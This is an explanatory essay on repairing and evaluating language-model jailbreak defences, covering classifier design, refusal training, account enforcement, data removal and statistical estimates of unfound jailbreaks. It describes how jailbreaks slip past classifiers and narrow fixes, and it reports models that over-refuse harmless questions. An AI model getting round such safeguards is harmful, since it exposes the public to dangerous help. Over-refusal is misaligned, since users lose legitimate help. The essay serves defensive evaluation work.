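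The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so Anthropic put a small, cheap classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage setup cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

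The last step was to reuse work that the main model had already done. A linear probe takes the model's activations, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, while σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute *x* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averages the total over several consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), so that a whole answer isn't flagged because of one odd word. The final system uses a probe for the first check, and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second.

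| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost, with the older design as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 9 | None in the main exercise | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | The lowest of the four | None | 0.04 |

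If the older design in this comparison had the same 23% overhead as the published 2025 system, the final system's overhead is under 1%. The final system also disrupts legitimate users less. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million. The figure for the 2025 system was 3,800 in every million, though the two figures come from different periods and traffic.

A redesign can block a whole kind of attack while annoying fewer people, which patching the old classifiers would not have achieved. But a redesign is slow, and it still leaves gaps that someone can find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that nobody in the main exercise found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but that expert red-teamers working outside that exercise did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

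Some of the jailbreaks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49.0%. The gap between those two scores suggests that some attacks reduce the model's performance much less than others. Attackers can look for those, so reduced performance is a weak reason to leave such attacks unfixed.

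### Changing what the model refuses

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it still works when an attack gets past the classifiers. But a developer can make a model look safer just by making it refuse more.

In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of severe requests, up from 90.0% for GPT-5.2, but answered only 69.6% of harmless questions, down from 84.8%. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.4 and answered 91.7% of the harmless questions, so that level of safety did not require the extra refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, responding safely to 99.8% of severe requests and answering 97.8% of harmless questions. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher on severe requests and 1.1 points lower on harmless ones.

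Attacks written to defeat refusals are a harder test. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. This is unsurprising because OpenAI put most of GPT-5.6's new protection into the classifiers around the model. For Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals, and it refused 91.5%.

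The comparison favours Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors. But half the prompts were written by an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and even if all of Astra's failures fell in that half, it would still have refused 83% of those prompts. Astra had clearly learned something more general than how to recognise its training examples.

The smaller models that followed in September did less well. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, although some of Luna's score may reflect a general tendency to refuse. A developer can't assume that one model's robustness extends to related models.

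A fix for one model may not extend to its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company disclosed that it had seen jailbreak resistance worsen and had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

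Developers can move the boundary by making a model refuse more kinds of request, in the hope that the disguised ones will be among them. This differs from restoring the model's resistance, which would mean that it refused the same prohibited request however the user disguised it. If the bookshop's chatbot stopped recognising disguised questions about endings, the shop could forbid it to discuss final chapters at all. That would probably work, but customers with innocent questions about the epilogue would no longer get answers.

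Outside testers had noticed a related problem in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request before release, while the early version of Astra refused 2.1%.

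SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. On November 6, it received updated versions, and the new model refused every request with the classifiers still off. The update quickly fixed a serious gap, but the 100% refusal rate comes from the same test that had exposed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about other dangerous biology requests.

The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared. Layered safeguards should work this way, but a test of the whole system can then miss the loss of one layer. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak could get past the classifiers, and that developers may switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's refusals would have been most of the remaining protection.

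Episodes like this are the reason for regression tests. Rerunning old jailbreaks is poor evidence about new ones, but it is an easy way to discover that an old fix has stopped working, and developers have reason to do it whenever they change the model or its classifiers. OpenAI's activation classifiers need particular care because each model requires its own, so a fix in one model's classifier doesn't carry over to the next model unless somebody rebuilds it. A useful regression test also includes harmless requests, since a fix may still work after an update but interfere with many more of them.

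### Acting against accounts and restricting access

Banning an attacker's account takes away their chance to keep experimenting but leaves the jailbreak unfixed. The developer can ban an account without understanding how the attack works. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, or a series of requests that becomes steadily more harmful. These patterns can reveal an attacker even when each message looks acceptable on its own.

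Enforcement fails when monitoring doesn't detect misuse. A jailbreak that produces exploit code without triggering an alarm won't lead to a ban, so enforcement and classifiers can fail together. Attackers may also open more accounts or spread their work across several. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes fragmented projects and stolen accounts of trusted users.

Mistaken account enforcement harms legitimate users. OpenAI calls enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. A security researcher who tries thirty times to reproduce a flaw looks a lot like a criminal trying to exploit one. Banning a business that builds a product on an OpenAI model could also punish thousands of people for one user's behaviour. OpenAI therefore lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that it can act against the offending user alone.

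Instead of banning an account that looks risky, OpenAI can set Astra to refuse most of the dual-use cyber work it normally allows. This is a sensible compromise because the extra refusals mainly affect the people with the most suspicious records, though some of them will be innocent.

Restricting access instead denies the riskiest help to everyone and then makes exceptions. OpenAI tested Daybreak Blue, its programme for security professionals, on a set of tasks in which security teams simulate attacks on their own systems. Astra completed 7.4% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 76.9% with vetted access. Even with vetted access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of them presumably outside what the programme is meant to permit.

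This fix blocks more than a patch does because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Ordinary users can't get the restricted help by simply asking, but they could still get it with a jailbreak that defeats the restriction or through a vetted person's account, which is why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. The main drawback is for legitimate users who haven't been vetted, such as a volunteer who maintains free software and has just heard that it contains a serious flaw.

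OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Some of the extra activity was surely harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged the friction. It let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. A student who wants an old piece of malware explained, for example, doesn't need the most capable model. For Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

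### Removing dangerous material from training

All the fixes above leave the dangerous ability in the model and try to control who can use it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring the ability. If this works, it protects against every jailbreak, because no input can extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

Removing material from a model's training data may take away only part of the related ability. Suppose a developer's current model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its next one would score 90%. The developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the new model scores 80% instead. The removal has prevented 10 points of a 60-point gain, or a sixth.

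A result like this is plausible because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant for programming. A model that understands software well can work out a good deal about how to break it. Removal may be more effective in biology, where a harmful project probably depends more on specific facts.

Removing knowledge helps most with models that anyone can download, since users can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can strip out refusals. A company that hosts its own models has less need of it. Removal can't fix a model that is already in use, because the developer has to train a new one. It also affects all users alike, so a vetted security team that needs the missing knowledge can't get it by applying for access unless the developer also maintains a second model that still has it.

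### Signs that a fix is too narrow

An easy way to check a fix is to reword the reported attack. If the original now fails but a paraphrase using the same strategy succeeds, the fix has blocked particular wording without removing the weakness.

A stronger check uses attacks from the same family that the developer did not use to make the fix. Suppose a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before the fix. Afterwards, the original never works, and the generated variants used in training work 2% of the time. If the variants that the developer held back still work 25% of the time, the classifier has learned the examples much better than the family they came from. The developer has to set these variants aside before making the fix, because any that turn out to work will be very tempting to add to the training data.

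If the program that wrote the training variants also writes the held-out attacks, it will tend to write them in the same style, and the fix will look broader than it is. OpenAI used a separate attacker program for Astra, which was a better test. A person who knows what the fix is and wants to beat it is an even better test.

A developer can also test the layers one at a time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a single classifier stops the reported attack and every other layer lets it through, an attacker only has to get around that classifier. After a broader fix, several layers should catch the attack, or the model should at least refuse some of the time on its own.

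If the testers who found the original jailbreak break the fixed system with a closely related attack, and do it faster than before, the fix was probably narrow. The UK institute forecast that more red teaming of GPT-5.6 would find "similar" jailbreaks, while OpenAI said it had worked to fix the "specific" ones the institute reported. Both wordings suggest that at least some of the fixes covered particular attacks better than the families those attacks belonged to.

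Harmless requests that resemble the attack are also worth testing, because a fix can be both too narrow and too broad. This happens when it relies on a superficial feature that attackers can drop but honest users can't avoid. Under the bookshop's rule against changed titles, for example, the customer who wants to spoil novels can describe the cover instead, while someone who sincerely asks about *Great Expectorations* is refused.

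## What a red team's results say about jailbreaks not yet found

A tester spends a week trying to get the bookshop's repaired chatbot to reveal a book's ending, and all 300 attempts fail. The owner wants to know how likely the next customer is to succeed. The tester can't say exactly, but can work out how high the success rate per attempt could be before 300 failures in a row would be surprising.

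### When the testers find nothing

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence, so the run is evidence against large values of *p*. Statisticians often draw the line where the coincidence has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the solution is about *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 1%.

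The test can't exclude a true success rate of 1%, though the rate could be far lower or even zero. At 1%, a customer who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. To show with the same confidence that this customer has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 29,000 failed attempts in a row.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester who has one idea and rewords it 300 times learns a lot about that idea and little about any other. The *AI Security Leaderboard* corrects for a similar problem among the jailbreaks it tries. Its researchers break each jailbreak down into the techniques it combines, ignore the techniques that all of them share, and measure how far each pair overlaps. From this they calculate an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. If all *n* count equally and every pair overlaps by *r*,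 the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the overlap is only 0.1, the tester's 300 attempts count as fewer than ten independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to more than 25%. This is only an illustration, because sharing techniques isn't quite the same as being statistically dependent. Still, a count of ten thousand attempts by one automated program may need to be reduced in a similar way.

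### When two teams find different jailbreaks

Testers who find jailbreaks must first check that they are real, because many automated scorers look for phrases typical of a compliant answer, which also appear in harmless replies. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives rough figures for such a scorer, which flags 90% of real jailbreaks but also 30% of harmless responses. If 5% of attempts succeed, the scorer flags 45 real jailbreaks and 285 false ones in 1,000 attempts, so about six in seven reported jailbreaks are false.

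Suppose two teams attack the same chatbot separately, and somebody checks everything they report. Team A finds 12 jailbreaks and team B finds 10. Two are on both lists, so the teams have found 20 distinct jailbreaks.

The overlap between the two teams' lists can help estimate how many jailbreaks are left to find. Microsoft explains in an account of applying this idea to software bugs that two groups searching the same space find more of the same things when the space is small. Two of team B's ten jailbreaks were also on team A's list. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the jailbreaks, team A has found about a fifth of them, so there are about 60 in total.

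That simple calculation tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's formula corrects for this. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ jailbreaks and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11)/3 − 1,

or about 47. The teams have found 20, so about 27 remain. This method is known as capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next.

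The estimate is very imprecise. The usual formula for its variance gives a 95% range from 12, which is fewer than the teams have already found, to 82. The result also depends heavily on a few shared reports:

| Jailbreaks on both lists | Distinct jailbreaks found | Estimated total | Estimated number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 142 | 120 |
| 1 | 21 | 71 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 47 | 27 |
| 3 | 19 | 35 | 16 |
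| 5 | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The Good-Turing method uses the same lists to estimate how likely the next report is to describe a new jailbreak. Of the teams' 22 reports, four describe the two jailbreaks that both teams found. Each of the other 18 describes a jailbreak that appears in no other report, so a report picked at random has an 18/22 chance of being new compared with the other 21. The chance that the next report is new is therefore about 82%.

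The probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect can be more useful than a count of such defects. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. It shows that the Good-Turing estimate of this probability is slightly too high on average, and recommends it as a cautious upper bound when deciding whether to release software.

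The estimate is at least as high as the truth only on average, so any single estimate can be too low. In a simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the truth averaged 27.7%, but the estimate met or exceeded the truth in only 53% of samples. A developer who treated it as a ceiling in a test of this size would be wrong nearly half the time.

### After the developer fixes the 20

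If each fix blocks only the jailbreak that prompted it, the other 27 still work. Suppose the teams together filed one report a day before the fixes. Since 82% of their next reports would have been new anyway, they now file one about every 1.2 days. Fixing 20 jailbreaks has hardly slowed them down, and every jailbreak they find now will be new because the old ones no longer work.

Suppose the fixes are broad enough to remove half of the unfound jailbreaks too, leaving about 13. If those 13 are as easy to find as the ones the fixes removed, the teams wait about 2.4 days for the next report. Most of the extra delay comes from blocking jailbreaks that nobody had reported.

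The original lists can't show how broad the fixes were, so the teams have to test again. The new estimate will be even less precise, because capture-recapture works worst when there are few jailbreaks left to find, which is when a developer would most like to rely on it. With 13 jailbreaks left, teams that do as well as before will find about three each. Chapman's formula then gives a total of 15 if the lists have nothing in common, and 7 if they share one jailbreak.

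### How jailbreak testing breaks the assumptions

Capture-recapture assumes that the system stays the same while both teams test it, that the teams work independently, and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. It also assumes that a reviewer can tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. Microsoft's account uses an imaginary product whose code never changes, even to fix bugs. But OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 between the UK institute's rounds of testing, so comparing one round's list with the next would have mixed up jailbreaks the testers missed with jailbreaks that no longer worked.

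The estimate can be far too low when some jailbreaks are harder to find than others. Imagine a system with 10 easy jailbreaks, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each of which it has a 4% chance of finding. Two teams would find about 12 each, with about 7 in common, so together they would find about 17. Chapman's formula would then give a total of about 20, which leaves about 3 to find, when about 93 actually remain.

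Real targets vary in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, participants tried to get the model to answer ten prohibited questions. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest.

Teams that read the same papers and start with the same public attacks find the same jailbreaks, which again makes the estimate too low. Teams that divide up the work find fewer jailbreaks in common, which makes it too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar error with two automated searches for citations in a text, one by label and the other by name. The search by name found only 21.4% of the citations that the search by label found, partly because an author needs to use only one or the other. This small overlap made the estimated total too large. If one red team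 specialises in biology and another in hacking, their lists may not overlap at all, even if few jailbreaks are left.

Whether two reports describe the same jailbreak is also a matter of judgement, and the estimated total can change with that judgement even when nobody has learned anything new about the chatbot. In the earlier example, a strict reviewer might reject both matches, which would raise the estimate from 47 to 142. A lenient reviewer who saw three more matches would lower it to 23.

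Good-Turing also assumes that the next attempts will resemble the previous ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies the method to automated software testing, assumes that the chance of finding each kind of behaviour stays about the same throughout. A good jailbreaker learns from every refusal, so these chances keep changing. Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next report from these testers will be new, but criminals may search quite differently.

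These failures are hard to notice because a badly wrong estimate can look the same as a good one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used related methods to estimate the number of actions by an AI agent that were missing from all of its incomplete logs. Unlike a red team, Theodoro had a complete record to check the estimates against. In a live test designed to suit the method, the 95% range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

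The range was much less reliable in simulations with less suitable data. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, the range contained the true value only 40% of the time in one setting. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that were hardest to see, the range contained the true value only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than usual.

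If two capable teams attack the same target and find few of the same jailbreaks, that is fairly good evidence that many remain unfound, provided the teams didn't divide up the work. Finding mostly the same jailbreaks is much weaker evidence that few remain, because the teams may share habits.

### Why more testing helps slowly

Software engineers have long studied how much safer a program becomes as people test it and fix the bugs they find. A bug that causes a failure in a fraction *ε* of tests survives *t* tests with probability *e*^(−*εt*), which falls quickly. But *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) notes that the failure rate of large systems falls much more slowly, roughly as *k*/*t* for some constant *k*. An engineer named Adams first measured this in IBM's mainframe operating systems.

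The explanation is that bugs differ in how often they cause trouble. After *t* tests, a bug's expected contribution to the failure rate is the chance that it is still there times how often it causes a failure:

*ε* × *e*^(−*εt*)

Testers have probably already removed a common bug, while a very rare one hardly ever causes a failure. A bug in between contributes the most, peaking at about 0.37/*t* when *ε* = 1/*t*. A large program has bugs of so many different frequencies that some are always near this peak. As testing continues, rarer and rarer bugs become the main cause of failures.

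As a result, software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Suppose jailbreaks behaved the same way with *k* = 5. After 100 hours of testing, the testers would find one every 20 hours. After 1,000 hours, and about 12 more fixes, they would find one every 200 hours. The next tenfold improvement would also take about 12 fixes, but it would require another 9,000 hours of testing.

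Brady and colleagues assume that each fix removes only the bug that caused the failure. A developer who can block whole families of jailbreaks may do much better, and the progress Davies's team saw between models suggests as much. But Rescorla found in 2004 that the data on security flaws could not rule out a worse possibility, that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years.

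The formula also assumes that testing covers the ways people will use the system. Brady and colleagues observe that a new tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that a previous tester had nearly finished testing. They recommend that testers work in parallel instead of one after another. For the same reason, a slowdown in one red team's discoveries may not mean that few weaknesses remain, because the team may be running out of ideas.

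*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares one attacker with a very large testing team. It supposes that Windows has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the benefit of ten million hours of testing a year.

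With a million bugs, Paddy and Brian each find one for every 1,000 hours of testing. After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Brian hasn't found Paddy's bug. Anderson's paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, which doesn't fit the paper's assumptions. The correct figures make the argument stronger.

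If Brian fixes all 10,000 bugs, Paddy needs about 1,010 hours to find another one instead of 1,000. Anderson sees more hope in a single change that removes many bugs, such as a new compiler that eliminates half of them. Paddy would then need 2,000 hours to find one. If a change eliminated 99% of the bugs, Paddy would need about a century.

Some of this applies to jailbreaks, since an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and the developer has to guard against all of them. But assuming that every bug is equally hard to find overstates Paddy's chances. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, Paddy will probably start with an easy one that Brian has already fixed. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla's paper on the data, describes Anderson's case as theoretical and dependent on a large number of low-probability flaws. Paddy can also test a copy of Windows in private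 for as long as it takes, whereas someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the developer and may lose the account.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts each attempt as a success or a failure and ignores how close it came. But language models answer partly at random, so a request that fails in one test may still succeed once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than its developer could test.

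For each request in a small test, the researchers measure the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful answer. They convert it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the most dangerous requests, the share *S* that score above *ψ* tends to follow a simple pattern:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 requests, they set *S* to 1/90,000, solve for *ψ* and convert *ψ* back into a probability. In the bookshop, this would mean noting which messages nearly made the chatbot reveal an ending, and using them to predict the worst message of the Christmas season.

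The group, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on several older Claude models, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts of the single most dangerous request were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

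A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean that the most dangerous request works once in ten tries or once in a thousand. The forecast is still far more informative than finding no successes in the same 900 requests, which by the rule of three would be consistent with up to 300 successes in 90,000.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Their predictions of whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

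The method assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests and that the people sending them don't adapt, so it is better at predicting how often casual misuse will succeed than what a determined attacker will find. Even a representative sample of ordinary use is hard to get. *SCARCE* (2026), which also tried to estimate jailbreaks as rare events, started with a public collection of about 200 distinct harmful behaviours and added variants to reach about 2,000, but still judged the data too limited to represent real users. It also had to leave the proportion of attackers among users as a number the reader can adjust.

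### A bounty that found no universal jailbreak

Before Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). To win the full reward, a participant had to get the prototype to answer all ten questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports met this standard.

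The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is consistent with a rate of up to 3/4,720, or one for about every 1,600 hours of searching. A team of ten working full time would put in 1,600 hours in four weeks. So the bounty was good evidence that a lone amateur would not find one in a weekend, but rather weak evidence that a well-funded group would fail.

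Two details weaken this result further. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have released it in that form. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic didn't count it because it relied on an error in how Anthropic had set up the system. Excluding it is fair in a test of classifiers, but a criminal could still have used the error.

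On the other hand, many of the highest-scoring reports earned points with long or vague answers that weren't very useful. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions. The safeguards may therefore have been stronger than the scores suggest.

Anthropic later ran similar exercises on newer designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that participants made about 198,000 attempts against the final design over 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Earlier participants had found four in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only about one. If the two designs were equally strong, all four jailbreaks would still occur in the attempts against the older design more than a third of the time by chance.

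The number of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly better evidence, because there were more of them. Participants found one in the final design. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

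The UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that people found one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of testing Anthropic's classifiers. It also reports that an automated search later found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic confirmed would have met the bounty's standard.

Neither success contradicts the result of the first bounty. The institute tested a deployed system, which can't refuse nearly half of its traffic as the prototype did, and Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with less time. But the bounty does not show that classifiers of this kind have no universal jailbreaks. The rule of three covers only further attempts like the ones already made, and an automated search is very different from an attempt by a 184th participant.

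## Setting the standard before testing begins

In Anthropic's first bounty, people searched for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak that met the bounty's criteria. Whether that is long enough depends on who might attack the model, what they want from it and how much harm they could do. Someone has to decide these things, preferably before testing starts.

The simplest standard would be "no jailbreaks". Davies's team jailbroke every model it tried, so all of them would fail, whether the jailbreak took ten minutes or seven hours. If a model had no jailbreaks, no number of failed attempts could prove it. Under this standard, a jailbreak that produces a rude limerick would also count the same as one that helps build a weapon. The bookshop could meet the standard only by switching off its chatbot. A company with a standard like this will probably release its model anyway,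 and make the real decision for reasons it hasn't written down.

### Why the bar should come first

When the results arrive, the company has a finished model, a launch date and competitors, so it will be tempted to find a reason to accept them. Suppose there are five sensible ways to score the tests, and a badly protected model has a 20% chance of passing on each. If the company chooses one in advance, the bad model passes 20% of the time. If it sees all five scores first and then settles on one the model passed, even if it honestly believes that score matters most, the bad model passes about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5, assuming the scores are independent).

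Governments also need a standard for judging safeguards. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials feared that users would bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. With an agreed standard, both sides would at least have known what evidence could settle the matter.

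The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a sensible order of work. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them and plans how to reassess them regularly. Its last step is to decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A standard set in advance can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used to define future safety levels by lists of specific controls, but the company dropped the lists because it found them "overly rigid". That is a good reason to specify the result safeguards must achieve and leave the method open. A company can also change its standard, as long as it explains the change and makes it before seeing the results the change would affect.

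### Harms, attackers and the help they need

A developer must first decide which harms count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Economic damage counts as severe only if it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, so a gang that used a jailbroken model to steal $5 billion would not have caused severe harm under this definition. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but the framework's standard doesn't apply to those harms.

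Other companies' frameworks cover different harms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". It also covers large-scale manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. Anthropic's table of thresholds includes chemical and biological weapons but has no row for cyberattacks. Two companies could therefore both report that their safeguards are sufficient but mean safeguards against different dangers.

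The next step is to define the attackers, who differ in skill, money and patience. For known biological weapons, the companies have similar people in mind. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, and Google DeepMind refers to attackers with low to medium resources. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. This team might need only a week to get past safeguards that would delay the graduate for a year.

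The standard should specify the expected attacker's skill in jailbreaking separately from their skill in biology. Someone with no laboratory experience may be very good at jailbreaks or know where to buy one, so testers need more detail than "novice". The standard should also specify the attacker's patience, since someone who gives up after one banned account is much easier to stop than someone who opens thirty. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) requires the red team to have at least the same "affordances" as the expected attackers, meaning opportunities such as time and tools.

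Companies still have to decide what help would matter to these people. A model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook, so companies compare the model's help with what an attacker could get without it. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for new biological weapons.

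All three baselines rightly stay fixed while models improve. Suppose each new model makes a novice 25% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. A company that always used the previous model as its baseline might consider each increase too small to matter, yet ten increases would multiply the novice's chance of success by more than nine.

The test requests should also resemble what a careful attacker would ask. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI built one of its two sets of requests by excluding those that look harmless once the user leaves out the motive. For example, "how to get a gun to shoot a crowd" becomes "how to get a gun". If a safeguard blocks only the longer version, an attacker can get past it by not stating the motive.

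### Four ways to measure sufficiency

A *success rate on a fixed test set* costs the least to measure. Anyone can repeat the test, and every company can use the same one. MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, applies widely known jailbreaks to a model and reports the "Resilience Gap", the difference between its safety with and without them. The gap isolates the effect of the jailbreaks, but it can make a less safe model look better. If one model's safety score falls from 95 to 85 and another's falls from 60 to 55, the second has the smaller gap but is much less safe.

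A fixed set of jailbreaks also leaves out attacks that nobody has devised yet, and scorers that look for compliant phrases have become even less reliable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe form of help. A model asked about building explosives might cheerfully list licensed pyrotechnicians, which such a scorer could count as a successful jailbreak.

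*Attacker effort to a universal jailbreak* is closer to what developers are trying to increase. With this measure, a company can say that breaking its safeguards should cost more than a criminal can spend. But the result depends on who searches, how, and what they can see. FAR.AI expresses effort in dollars, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that its figures are the cost of finding an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, not a market price.

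A jailbreak also has to be found only once before others can use it. If finding one costs $20,000, the finder can recover that cost by selling it to 500 people for $40 each. A standard based on effort therefore works best alongside monitoring that detects jailbreaks in circulation and a team that fixes them quickly.

*Expected harm* is what people ultimately care about. In its simplest form, it is

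*H* = *N* × *q* × *u* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of people who would try each year, *q* is the share who get past the safeguards, *u* is how much the model's help raises their chance of carrying out an attack, and *D* is the damage an attack would do. Red teaming can help to estimate *q*. In *An Example Safety Case*, the testers' results form curves that relate the number of harmful requests they fulfilled to the time they spent evading the safeguards.

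Suppose 100 people a year would try, 5% would get past the safeguards, the help would raise their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 50 deaths a year, from one attack about every 200 years. But if each of the first three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the expected harm could be anywhere from about 2 to 1,350 deaths a year. A company could therefore get the answer it wanted without making an absurd assumption. The calculation is still worth doing, because it shows which guess matters most and lets a company weigh harm against benefits.

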